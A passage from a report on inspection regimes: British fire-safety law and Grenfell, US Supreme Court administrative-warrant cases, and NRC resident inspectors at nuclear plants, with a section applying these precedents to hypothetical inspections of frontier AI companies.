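Fires therefore continued to expose gaps in the law. After a fire in a stand at Bradford City's football ground killed 56 people in 1985, a 1987 Act dealt with sports grounds and also let fire authorities close a dangerous building themselves instead of applying to a court. A fire at King's Cross underground station killed 31 people in November 1987, and regulations for underground stations followed in 1989. People also died in buildings that the law already covered, including ten in a 1979 fire at the Woolworths department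 store in Manchester, 16 years after Parliament had legislated for shops.

It is hard to tell how many lives the certificates saved. Hotel fires that kill ten or more people have been rare in Britain since certificates became compulsory for hotels, but over the same decades smoking declined, furniture became less flammable and smoke alarms became cheap. Total fire deaths are not much help, because most occur in ordinary homes, which the 1971 Act deliberately left out.

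### The occupier's own assessment and article 27

From the late 1990s, many employers had to hold a fire certificate and assess the risk of fire in their workplaces. *The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005*, which took full effect in England and Wales in October 2006, abolished the certificate but kept the assessment. The "responsible person", usually an employer, owner or managing agent, must assess the risk of fire, take suitable precautions and keep the assessment up to date.

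The Order covers almost every kind of building except private homes, so ministers no longer have to designate each new type of premises. But it also ended the guaranteed visit by a fire officer, and a building can now open and operate for years without one having seen it. The responsible person may do the assessment or hire somebody, and for a long time the law set no qualification for assessors. This arrangement resembles the system for factory boilers after 1901, with one difference. The boiler examiner's employer, usually an insurer, would have to pay if the boiler burst, whereas a freelance fire risk assessor may have more to fear from annoying a client than from a fire.

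Under Article 27 of *The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005*, fire service inspectors can still enter any premises they have reason to believe they need to enter, at any reasonable time. They need no suspicion, notice or warrant. They can demand records and plans, take samples to find out whether a material is flammable, and have a dangerous article dismantled or tested. If they find a fault, they can serve an enforcement notice (the equivalent of a workplace inspector's improvement notice) or a prohibition notice closing all or part of the building.

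Inspectors can use the power only where they can enter "without the use of force". An occupier who refuses entry commits an offence, but the inspector cannot break down the door, as a firefighter can who reasonably believes that the building is on fire. In this respect the power is weaker than the 1947 one, under which a warrant could authorise forced entry. It is stronger than the equivalent power in the United States, where fire inspectors have needed a warrant if a warehouse owner turns them away since the Supreme Court's decision in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). In practice few British businesses refuse entry, and the limit on force matters much less than the number of inspectors.

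Fire services in England carried out 84,575 inspections, which they call audits, in the year to March 2011. By the year to March 2018 the figure had fallen by 42%, to 49,423. It has since mostly stayed at around 50,000 a year, apart from a dip during the pandemic. That is about 3% of the premises the services know of, or an average of one visit to each every 33 years, though they inspect hospitals and blocks of flats much more often than accountants' offices. Inspectors have judged between a third and two-fifths of the premises they visit unsatisfactory. This share can't be applied to all buildings, because inspectors go to the riskier ones first, but it suggests that many responsible persons are poor judges of their own precautions. Inspectors deal with most unsatisfactory premises by informal letter.

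### Grenfell Tower

Just before one in the morning on 14 June 2017, a fridge-freezer caught fire in a fourth-floor flat in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of council housing in west London. The fire spread through the kitchen window to the cladding, which builders had added to the outside of the tower in a refurbishment finished the year before. The cladding panels were thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The fire reached the roof within about 35 minutes of the first emergency call, and it killed 72 people.

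Officials had been inside the building many times. The local council's building inspectors visited during the refurbishment, and the council certified the finished work in July 2016. An assessor hired by the tower's managers wrote several fire risk assessments. In November 2016, after an audit, the London fire authority sent the managers a notice listing faults in the fire doors, the smoke vents, the controls that let firefighters take over the lifts, and other things, with a deadline in May 2017. Some of these faults mattered on the night of the fire, but the notice did not list the cladding.

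One reason was that lawyers and fire services disagreed about whether the 2005 Order applied to a block's outside walls. It did apply to the parts that residents share, such as stairs, corridors and lifts, but not to the inside of their flats. If the Order covered the outside walls, an inspector could have used article 27 to take a piece of the panel and have it tested; otherwise, he had no special right to examine the cladding. Fire services generally treated walls as a matter for building control, whose inspectors had already approved them.

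The other reason was that looking at the panels would not have been enough. From the ground, a panel with a plastic core looks just like one with a much safer core. To find the danger, somebody had to doubt the paperwork, cut a sample and send it to a laboratory. After the fire, the government arranged such tests, which helped to identify more than 400 tall buildings in England with similar cladding. Almost all of them had gone through the normal approval system. The London Fire Brigade had already written to every council in the capital to warn them about external panels two months before Grenfell, after a fire at a tower block in Shepherd's Bush.

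The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, reported in 2019 and 2024. It found that the cladding was the main reason the fire spread as it did, and that all the deaths were avoidable. The manufacturers of the panels and insulation had misled their customers about how the products behaved in fire. The council's building control department had not properly checked the design or the materials. The fire risk assessor had exaggerated some of his qualifications and invented others. The government had known for years that combustible cladding was dangerous and had failed to act.

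The inquiry also found a failure in how the brigade used the oldest of its powers, which lets crews enter buildings to gather the information they need to fight a fire. That power is now in the section of the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 headed *Obtaining information and investigating fires*. Crews had visited Grenfell, but the brigade's database held almost nothing about the tower that was useful to the officer in charge that night. Commanders had no training in how combustible cladding burns, and for about an hour after they should have begun an evacuation, they kept telling residents to stay in their flats.

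Grenfell is the clearest British example of inspection giving false assurance. Each person who checked the building could believe that someone else had dealt with the walls. The fire officers could rely on building control, and building control could rely on the designers and on product certificates. Those certificates were based on tests that the manufacturers had chosen or manipulated. More visits of the same kind would only have added to the false assurance. The tower needed one inspector with a clear duty to look at the walls and enough expertise to distrust the certificates.

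### After Grenfell

The Fire Safety Act 2021 settled the argument about walls by making clear that the Order applies to the structure and outside walls of any building with two or more homes, including cladding and balconies, and to the front doors of flats. Since January 2023, regulations have also required the managers of tall residential blocks in England to tell the fire service what the outside walls are made of. Crews then don't have to find this out during a visit, provided the manager's information is right.

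The Building Safety Act 2022 went much further for residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. It created a Building Safety Regulator, initially within HSE, the workplace safety regulator. A developer must get the regulator's approval before building work starts and again before residents move in. Once a building is occupied, the people responsible for it must register it and give the regulator a written safety case explaining how they are managing the risks of fire and collapse. The regulator's officers can enter premises and, with a warrant, homes. Approval before construction is probably the most valuable change, since rejecting a dangerous panel on a drawing is far cheaper than stripping it from a finished tower. But in 2025, decisions on new buildings that were supposed to take 12 weeks often took more than six months, and developers blamed the regulator for holding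 up housing.

Disasters seem to have affected which proposals got parliamentary time, and they gave ministers examples to cite in their speeches. But the dates don't show that Parliament only regulates the kind of building that last burned. Proposals for shops and hotels existed years before the fires at Henderson's and the Rose and Crown, and officials would probably have got both laws through eventually. Keighley is the best example of a fire that changed policy, because the government first refused new powers and then gave way.

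The gaps in each law show the pattern more strongly. Parliament first covered factories but not shops, then added shops but not hotels. Ministers later gained the power to extend the law by order, but did not use it for dance halls. The 2005 Order closed the gaps between types of building, but the next disaster came from a part of the building that nobody was sure it covered. The 2022 Act leaves a gap below its 18-metre threshold. In September 2019 fire destroyed a four-storey block of flats in Worcester Park in south London, and two months later fire spread rapidly up the cladding of a student block in Bolton that was just under 18 metres tall. Everyone got out of both buildings alive, and Parliament kept the threshold.

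## The American warrant cases: when an inspector may enter without consent

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament can give inspectors almost any power of entry it chooses. Congress has less freedom because courts will not enforce a law that conflicts with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and lets judges issue warrants only on "probable cause". In one of the first modern inspection cases, however, the government lost because Congress had drafted the law badly.

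Ira Cardiff, president of an apple-processing company in Yakima, Washington, refused to let inspectors from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) see his factory. According to the FDA's *Alleged refusal to permit factory inspection*, a court fined him $300. The food law made it a crime to refuse an inspection "as authorized by section 704", but section 704 authorised inspectors to enter only after "obtaining permission".

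An appeals court threw out the conviction, and the Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Cardiff* (1952). The Justice Department had argued that factory inspections uncovered about 80% of violations and that the FDA had too few inspectors to rely on sampling finished goods. Justice William Douglas replied that this might be true, but the law was still unclear. It could mean that withdrawing permission after giving it was a crime, but then nobody could say how long a permission lasted. Or it could mean that inspection required consent and that withholding consent was a crime. Neither reading gave a factory manager fair warning that refusing entry was a crime.

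Congress rewrote the section in 1953. Under the current text, the U.S. Code's *Inspection* section, inspectors may enter at reasonable times after showing their credentials and handing over a written notice. According to *Administrative Inspections* (1989), Congress considered and rejected requiring the FDA to get either the firm's consent or a judge's warrant. A legislature can avoid the problem in Cardiff's case with one clear sentence on whether the occupier may refuse. The Court did not have to decide in that case whether the Constitution allows a law to deny the occupier that choice.

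### From Frank to Camara

In February 1958 a Baltimore resident complained of rats in her basement. A city health inspector looking for the source found a decaying house nearby with about half a ton of rodent droppings, straw and rubbish behind it. The occupant, Frank, would not let him see the basement. The inspector had no warrant, but a court fined Frank $20 for refusing.

In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), the Supreme Court upheld the fine by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that the founders had objected to officials ransacking homes for smuggled goods and evidence of crime, whereas this inspector only wanted to get rid of rats, so the visit touched at most the "periphery" of what the Constitution protected. Baltimore had used the power since 1801, and its inspectors needed grounds for suspicion, had to come by day and could not force the door. Frankfurter also considered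 a looser kind of warrant for periodic inspections, but rejected it as a "synthetic search warrant" that would weaken the real one.

Eight years later the Court adopted roughly what Frankfurter had rejected. In November 1963 a housing inspector making a routine annual visit to a San Francisco apartment building learned that a tenant, Roland Camara, was living on the ground floor, apparently in violation of the building's permit. Inspectors asked three times to enter without a warrant, and Camara refused each time. The city charged him with an offence that carried up to six months in jail.

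In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with Camara. Justice Byron White wrote that it would be odd if the Constitution fully protected people only when the police suspected them of a crime. Inspections could also lead to prosecution, since cities enforced their housing codes through the criminal courts. But White's main concern was the discretion of the official at the door. An occupant could not know whether the housing code required an inspection of that home, how far the inspector could go, or whether he had proper authority. The occupant could challenge the inspector only by refusing entry and risking a conviction.

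Camara also argued that a judge should issue a warrant only if the inspector had reason to believe that his particular home broke the rules. The Court disagreed. Nobody can see faulty wiring from the street, and the occupant may not know about it either, so a city that waited for suspicion would miss most of the danger. For an administrative warrant, probable cause exists if the city has reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect and the building meets them. The standards can depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood.

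Suppose a city decides to inspect every apartment building more than 30 years old once every two years. If a tenant refuses entry, the inspector shows a magistrate the rule, the building's age and the date of the last inspection. If the building fits the rule, the magistrate issues a warrant that names the building and limits what the inspector may examine. The inspector does not have to give any reason to suspect a problem inside. In an emergency, such as an outbreak of disease, officials can still enter without a warrant.

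### The locked warehouse in Seattle

On the same day, the Court applied the rule to businesses in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). It reversed the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a routine citywide canvass and had received a suspended fine of $100.

White compared entry to a subpoena, a formal demand for documents. An agency's subpoena must be limited, relevant and specific, and a company can ask a judge to review it before being penalized for refusing. White saw no reason why an agency should face fewer limits when it entered the premises. He added that officials might reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes, and that judges might issue some warrants in advance to preserve surprise. He also declined to question licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business opens or sells a product.

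Justice Tom Clark, dissenting in both cases, predicted that magistrates would become rubber stamps and that refusals would soar. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants had refused 2,540 of 16,171 visits in 1966, about one in six. In San Francisco, where the law required people to let inspectors in, fewer than ten had refused in a year. Portland was a poor guide because its residents knew that nobody would come back with a warrant. Eleven years after the decisions, the government could not show the Court any widespread pattern of refusals to workplace inspectors. Clark's prediction about rubber stamps is harder to dismiss, because a magistrate who only checks an address against a plan will rarely refuse a warrant. The warrant requirement protects occupants mostly by making the agency write the plan down.

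### Barlow's and the workplace inspectors

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let federal inspectors enter almost any workplace without a warrant. In September 1975 an inspector came to Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about the firm. Nobody had, but the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant, and he kept the inspector out of the working area even after a court ordered him to allow the inspection.

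In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled five to three for Barlow. The Occupational Safety and Health Act covered nearly every employer but did not tell inspectors which ones to visit or how often, leaving officials in the field with "almost unbridled discretion". A warrant would show the owner that the agency had chosen the firm under a neutral plan. The plan could be based, for instance, on how many people worked in each industry in the area and how often the agency wanted to inspect each industry.

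The government argued that owners who could insist on a warrant would use the delay to hide hazards. The Court answered that most owners would consent anyway, and that if one refused, the agency could obtain an *ex parte* warrant, which a judge issues without hearing from the owner, and return unannounced. But even if the return is a surprise, the first visit has already alerted the owner. The agency can avoid this problem by getting the warrant before the first visit, though this requires more paperwork.

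### Mines, junkyards and the closely regulated industry

The Court had already made an exception for two trades. In 1970 it said that Congress had broad power to authorise inspections of liquor dealers, and in 1972 it upheld a warrantless search of a pawnshop's locked gun storeroom. Liquor and firearms were "closely regulated industries", meaning that they were regulated so heavily that some inspections need no warrant. The Court reasoned that people who enter such a trade know that inspectors will come and in effect accept it.

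In July 1978 a federal inspector went to a Wisconsin stone quarry to check whether the company had corrected 25 violations from an earlier visit. After about an hour the company's president, Douglas Dewey, stopped him and demanded a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled against the company by eight votes to one. Unlike the workplace safety law, the mine safety law covered a single dangerous industry, fixed the number of inspections each year and set out the standards that operators had to meet, so a warrant would have added little. The law also prohibited forcible entry. If an operator refused an inspection, the government had to ask a federal court for an order, and the operator could ask that court to protect its trade secrets.

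Dewey's company also argued that federal regulation of quarries dated only from 1966, too recently to create a tradition of close supervision. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that the pervasiveness and regularity of the regulation mattered more than its age. If age were the only test, he wrote, "absurd results would occur", because new industries with enormous potential dangers, such as nuclear power, could never be inspected without a warrant, however carefully Congress designed the scheme.

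The widest version of the exception came from a case about a Brooklyn junkyard. In November 1982 five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's yard, where he took cars apart and sold the pieces. He had neither the licence nor the record of his stock that New York law required. The officers copied serial numbers from vehicles and parts, found that some of the items were stolen, and arrested him.

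The Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the search by six votes to three and set out three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

1. The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the scheme work.
3. The law must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and by limiting their time, place and scope.

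New York had regulated car dismantlers only since 1973, but the Supreme Court treated them as a new branch of the junk trade, which New York City had supervised for at least 140 years. The Court also did not object to police officers doing the inspecting or finding evidence of crimes. The state's highest court had considered the law little more than an excuse to search for stolen goods, and in *People v. Scott* (1992) it rejected the warrant exception under the New York constitution.

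### Patel and review before compliance

Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests and to show the register to any police officer on demand. A hotel operator who refused could be jailed for up to six months, according to *Supreme Court Decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. A group of hotel owners challenged the inspection requirement, and the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

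Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that a hotel operator could be punished for refusing a demand without first having a chance to get a neutral review of it. This "precompliance review" need not be elaborate. A police officer could issue a subpoena, and an operator who objected could ask an administrative judge to review it. If the officer suspected that the operator would alter the register, the officer could guard it until the hearing. The city could still require hotels to keep the records, and officers could still see them with consent or an administrative warrant.

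The city also claimed that hotels were closely regulated. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Invalidates Los Angeles Law Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* (2015) notes that the Court had put only four industries in that category in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. Sotomayor wrote that hotels, unlike these industries, posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Most of the rules for hotels also applied to many other businesses, so treating those rules as close regulation would let a narrow exception "swallow the rule". The Court added that the ordinance would have failed the *Burger* test even if hotels had been closely regulated. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, read the decision as cutting back the whole doctrine.

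Lower courts have been more generous to inspectors. They have treated pharmacies, day-care centres, fisheries and jewellers as closely regulated, according to Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026). But they do not apply the label automatically. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit sent a case back for a trial judge to decide whether a business covered by the Kansas Pet Animal Act was closely regulated.

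### An unannounced visit to an AI company

Suppose Congress passed a short law that let officials enter any premises of a company developing frontier models, at any time and without notice, and examine any equipment, record or model. Anyone who refused could go to prison for a year.

This law would probably fail a Fourth Amendment challenge. Like the workplace safety law in *Barlow's*, it lets officials decide whom to visit and how often. It also punishes people for refusing a demand that no neutral party has reviewed, as the Los Angeles ordinance did. The government could save it only by showing that AI was closely regulated and that the law met all three *Burger* conditions.

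On the first point, Marshall's remark about nuclear power best supports the government's case. It suggests that a new industry can count as closely regulated if it is dangerous enough, and *Patel* also emphasised danger. But the remark was not necessary to a decision about quarries, so later courts need not follow it. Nuclear power has also been tightly controlled from the start, as private firms have needed a federal licence to run a reactor since Congress first let them own one in 1954. AI companies mostly follow the same tax, employment and consumer laws as everyone else, and *Patel* held that general laws of this kind did not make hotels a closely regulated industry. Nor could a court easily call AI a branch of an older supervised trade, as the Supreme Court did with car dismantlers. AI probably does not qualify now, but it could if Congress first required licences, set detailed safety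 standards and enforced them for some years.

If a court accepted that AI was closely regulated, the government could probably show a substantial interest. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which is about free speech rather than searches, argues that courts would find preventing AI risks important enough to justify regulating language models. It warns that some judges may find the risk of losing human control too abstract, and says the case would be easier to make for AI help with biological weapons.

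Necessity would be harder to show. Staff at an AI company could delete a log or stop an experiment within seconds of hearing that inspectors were at reception, so surprise matters at least as much as it does in a mine. But officials can keep the surprise by getting an *ex parte* warrant before they set out, and because so few companies train frontier models, the extra work for judges would be trivial. The government would have to explain why an inspector could not spend an hour getting a warrant first. In *Dewey* the Court deferred to Congress's view that warrants would hinder inspections, so a similar finding, backed by evidence, would help. The short law would fail the third condition in any case, because it does not limit the time, place or scope of inspections.

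A warrant plan looks much safer. Congress could require inspectors to visit every company that trains models above a set amount of computing power twice a year, on dates chosen at random, and again before the company deploys each new model internally. Before each visit, a judge would check that the company met the criteria and issue a warrant listing the systems and records that inspectors could examine. Inspectors would not need to suspect that a model was dangerous. Companies could lawfully ask to see a warrant, but refusing to obey it would be an offence.

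Because such a plan covers only a handful of companies, officials could write criteria that in practice fit just one, a weakness that a citywide housing plan does not have. Inspecting every covered company equally often would remove most of that discretion, but extra visits after a complaint or a worrying test result would still need specific grounds.

Congress could also use the route that *See* left open and require an inspection before a company may train or release a model. Companies would then have a reason to invite inspectors in, as steamboat owners had after 1852. Courts would still ask whether the inspection was reasonable. A state law might face a stricter test than a federal one, as *People v. Scott* shows for New York.

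### Remote access and other people's conversations

An inspector with a login to an AI company's systems could read training records, query an unreleased model or even copy its weights without leaving the office. Remote access is often more useful than entry for finding faults, but it is also more intrusive. Unlike a visit, a login can stay open for years, and the company may not know when anyone is using it.

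The Fourth Amendment would still apply if officials demanded information remotely instead of entering the premises. In *See*, White started from the limits on demands for documents and extended them to physical entry. A demand for the safety tests on one named model would easily meet those limits, provided the company could challenge it before facing a penalty, but a demand for a permanent login to everything would be much harder to defend.

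The closest recent test of continuous monitoring was a challenge to Maine's requirement that federally permitted lobster boats carry GPS trackers that report their positions minute by minute. Frank Thompson, a fisherman, argued that this was an unreasonable search because it tracked him even when he was not fishing. A federal appeals court ruled against him in November 2025, calling the tracking "minimally intrusive" and the same for the whole industry, according to CAI's *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on October 5, 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. The refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not mean the Court agrees with it.

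The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*, a summary of the libertarian think tank's brief supporting the fisherman, warns that any agency could now copy the scheme for any closely regulated industry, without a judge's approval or an end date. It argues that constitutional protection should not shrink as regulation grows. Courts usually reply that people in such a trade know about the supervision when they enter it, and that fixed rules stop officials from singling out individuals. That reply is fairly convincing for tracking a boat's position, but much weaker for a login that exposes all of a company's information, and weaker still for an industry that courts have not yet found to be closely regulated.

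It also does not cover customers, who have not entered any regulated trade. In *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026, police investigating a robbery had required Google to search its records of users' phone locations. According to Reason (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people reasonably expect privacy in those records and that police intrude on that privacy when they demand the records. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result but treated the records as the users' own property. The Court did not accept that users lose protection because a company stores the data, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Extends Fourth Amendment Protection to Location Data*.

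The Court did not rule on safety inspections in *Chatrie*, a criminal case, but conversations with an AI system can reveal at least as much as a map of someone's movements. Pfefferkorn (2026) notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that hundreds of millions of people use AI models every day and that some become very attached to them. Before chatbots, regulators were already collecting data about individuals from companies such as Uber and Airbnb. Hans (2018) described this practice in *Curing Administrative Search Decay* and argued that the inspection cases support it less well than they first appear to.

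An inspection law could avoid much of the difficulty by letting officials run their own tests on a model but barring them from customers' conversations unless a judge approved a search for a stated reason. Inspectors would lose some useful evidence, because some faults appear only when real people use a model.

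## Nuclear plants: resident inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees civilian reactors, stations each of its resident inspectors permanently at one nuclear power plant. They work on site all year, whereas the inspectors in the American warrant cases asked to go in and left the same day.

Until the late 1970s, NRC inspectors travelled to plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In 1974 the government began a two-year trial in which two inspectors lived near the four reactor sites they covered. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and sent out 20 resident inspectors the following year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line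 Nuclear Defenders*.

Before dawn on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material, so the health effects outside the plant were very small. The first Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff came from a regional office and arrived about six hours after the accident began.

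In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, while the reactor was running at low power. James Creswell, a regional NRC inspector, spent more than a year trying to get the agency to take the problem seriously, and he was still trying days before the Three Mile Island accident.

The Three Mile Island accident gave the NRC a strong reason to expand the resident inspector programme, but at first it slowed the expansion. By the end of September 1979, 40 residents were in place, nine short of the target, partly because the NRC had diverted staff to the plant. By 1981 every operating site had at least one resident. Each plant now has at least two, and in 2022 the NRC had about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

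### "Immediate unfettered access"

The residents' right of entry comes from section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations, which FindLaw reproduces. Anyone with a reactor licence or construction permit must let the NRC inspect related records, premises and activities. Once residents have identified themselves and met the plant's security and radiation rules, the plant must give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. They do not have to suspect a violation, give notice or get a warrant. The plant must also give them a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Its staff may not tell anyone that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

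Many companies disliked the draft rule. The NRC answered 26 sets of comments in its *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70* (1979). Sixteen objected to the size of the office, and General Atomics, a reactor company, compared providing the free room to quartering troops. Baltimore Gas & Electric argued that residents would duplicate its own quality assurance department's work. Another commenter wanted to keep inspectors away from trade secrets. The NRC refused because federal employees already had a legal duty to protect those secrets.

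Florida Power & Light objected on Fourth Amendment grounds, citing *Barlow's*, which the Supreme Court had decided a month earlier. The NRC replied that every licence holder had consented to inspection in advance, and that nuclear power fell within the Court's exception for closely regulated industries. The first answer is fairly weak, since a company that cannot run a reactor without a licence has little choice about consenting. The second gained support two years later, when Justice Marshall used nuclear power as his example in *Dewey*.

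### A resident's week

On an ordinary day a resident inspector visits the control room, reads the logbook and watches the operators at work. Over the week the inspector also walks through the plant looking at equipment, observes tests and repairs, and asks workers whether they have safety concerns. Some inspections take place at night or at weekends. Residents report to the NRC's regional office and headquarters in a daily conference call. Specialists visit to inspect subjects such as radiation protection.

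Much of the job is choosing what to look at. A plant's staff typically write several hundred reports a month about problems that need attention, and the residents have time to follow up only some of them. The choice is hardest when the reactor shuts down for refuelling. Parts that are normally out of reach become accessible, but workers are doing hundreds of jobs at once and the company wants to restart quickly.

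A resident inspector who finds a significant fault tells the plant's operators and the NRC's managers. Unlike British workplace inspectors, residents cannot order a shutdown themselves, although an environmental group asked for them to have this power in its comments on the 1979 rule. If NRC staff decide the fault is more than minor, they grade it green, white, yellow or red, based on how much it reduced the plant's margin of safety.

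After a green finding, the plant must fix the fault but usually faces no penalty. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a report on a plant in Michigan, lists two green violations and gives the owner 30 days to contest them. More serious findings bring extra inspections. The NRC can also fine a company or issue an order that changes, suspends or revokes its licence, and it could do the same to a plant that shut out a resident inspector. But it has rarely used the strongest of these powers. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in 28 years. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, where control room staff had been sleeping on duty.

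To reduce the risk of capture, the NRC limits resident inspectors to seven years at a plant, discourages them from socializing with plant employees, and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors. Industry fees fund most of the NRC's budget, but a plant cannot choose its inspector, whereas American steamboat owners in effect could before 1852.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

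In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's steel lid, which was about six inches thick. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes that passed through the lid, and over at least four years the acid had eaten through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

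If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. Workers found the cavity by chance while repairing a cracked tube, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

The plant had resident inspectors throughout, and they knew about many of the signs. Before 1998 the reactor lost about 0.06 gallons of water a minute to leaks that nobody could trace. The rate rose as high as 0.8 gallons, mostly because of a faulty valve, and was still 0.15 to 0.25 after the company repaired the valve. The inspectors did not pursue the difference because the NRC's limit was one gallon a minute. Boric acid also clogged the air coolers in the containment building so badly that staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The acid blocked the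 radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and rust appeared in those filters.

In 2000 a company official said he had shown one of the residents photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor lid. The resident told GAO that he did not remember them, but that he would not have thought them important at the time because he would have assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The company recorded that it had cleaned the lid, but it had not finished the job.

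More access would not have helped, because the residents did not know what the rust and acid might mean. Specialists elsewhere in the NRC might have known, because the agency had known about boric acid corrosion since at least 1979, but nobody told them about the signs. The regional office was also short of staff and was concentrating on plants with worse reputations. It considered FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, a "good performer", so it inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions about it. The NRC introduced the colour grades in April 2000, and every grade the plant received from then until the hole was discovered was green.

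In August 2001, after inspections at a South Carolina plant had found large cracks in similar tubes, the NRC asked companies to check the most vulnerable reactors by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency compromised and let it run until mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had used guidance meant for a different kind of decision, that it had underestimated the risk, and that even this low estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted. For more than a year the NRC did not explain why it had agreed to the delay.

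Ignorance and misplaced trust are enough to explain the resident inspectors' mistakes, without assuming that they had grown too friendly with the staff. The decision to delay the shutdown looks more like regulatory capture. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, though the NRC's chairman disputed this. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to keep the plant running.

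An NRC task force concluded that the damage could have been prevented and made 51 recommendations. Senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and required more thorough examinations of reactor lids. But it rejected GAO's advice to look for early signs that a company was becoming careless about safety, saying this would mean interfering in management. The compromise had let FirstEnergy run the plant for about six more weeks, but the plant then stayed shut for two years, at a cost to the company of about $640 million.

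### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

On March 25, 2026, the NRC voted for the largest changes to its inspection programme since 2000. In 2024 Congress had asked for a more efficient programme, and in 2025 President Trump had ordered the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. These and earlier changes together cut routine inspection time by 38%, from about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site to a little over 1,200. Plants keep their two residents, who will take over some of visiting specialists' work, and inspectors will review some documents remotely, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

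The NRC justified the cuts by citing the industry's record. NRC staff reported in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that events that could have led to serious accidents had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, emergency reactor shutdowns had roughly halved, and findings worse than green had dropped by about 70%. The first two figures are fairly good evidence of improvement, because these events occur whether or not an inspector is present. The third is weaker evidence, because less inspection also produces fewer findings. Slow corrosion like that at Davis-Besse might not appear in any of the three figures until very late.

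Two of the changes relate directly to what went wrong at Davis-Besse. Teams that check how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems will have two inspectors instead of four, and will visit every three years instead of every two. These inspections have produced more findings than any other kind, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a fault in an inspection report. It had introduced a similar restriction in 2000, after which inspectors stopped reporting the leaks and rust at Davis-Besse because they considered them too minor. Plants must still correct small faults that inspectors find, but an unrecorded fault is harder for the next resident inspector, or a specialist in another office, to connect with a later one.

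Critics worry that the industry will increasingly police itself. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, Nilsen (2026) reported that Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, had pointed to Japan, where companies' self-inspections missed safety problems before the Fukushima disaster. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find". Keeping resident inspectors addresses part of this concern, provided the NRC can fill the posts. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, according to the NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The NRC has not yet decided whether the next generation of reactors needs resident inspectors.

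### The IAEA and the sites Iraq did not declare

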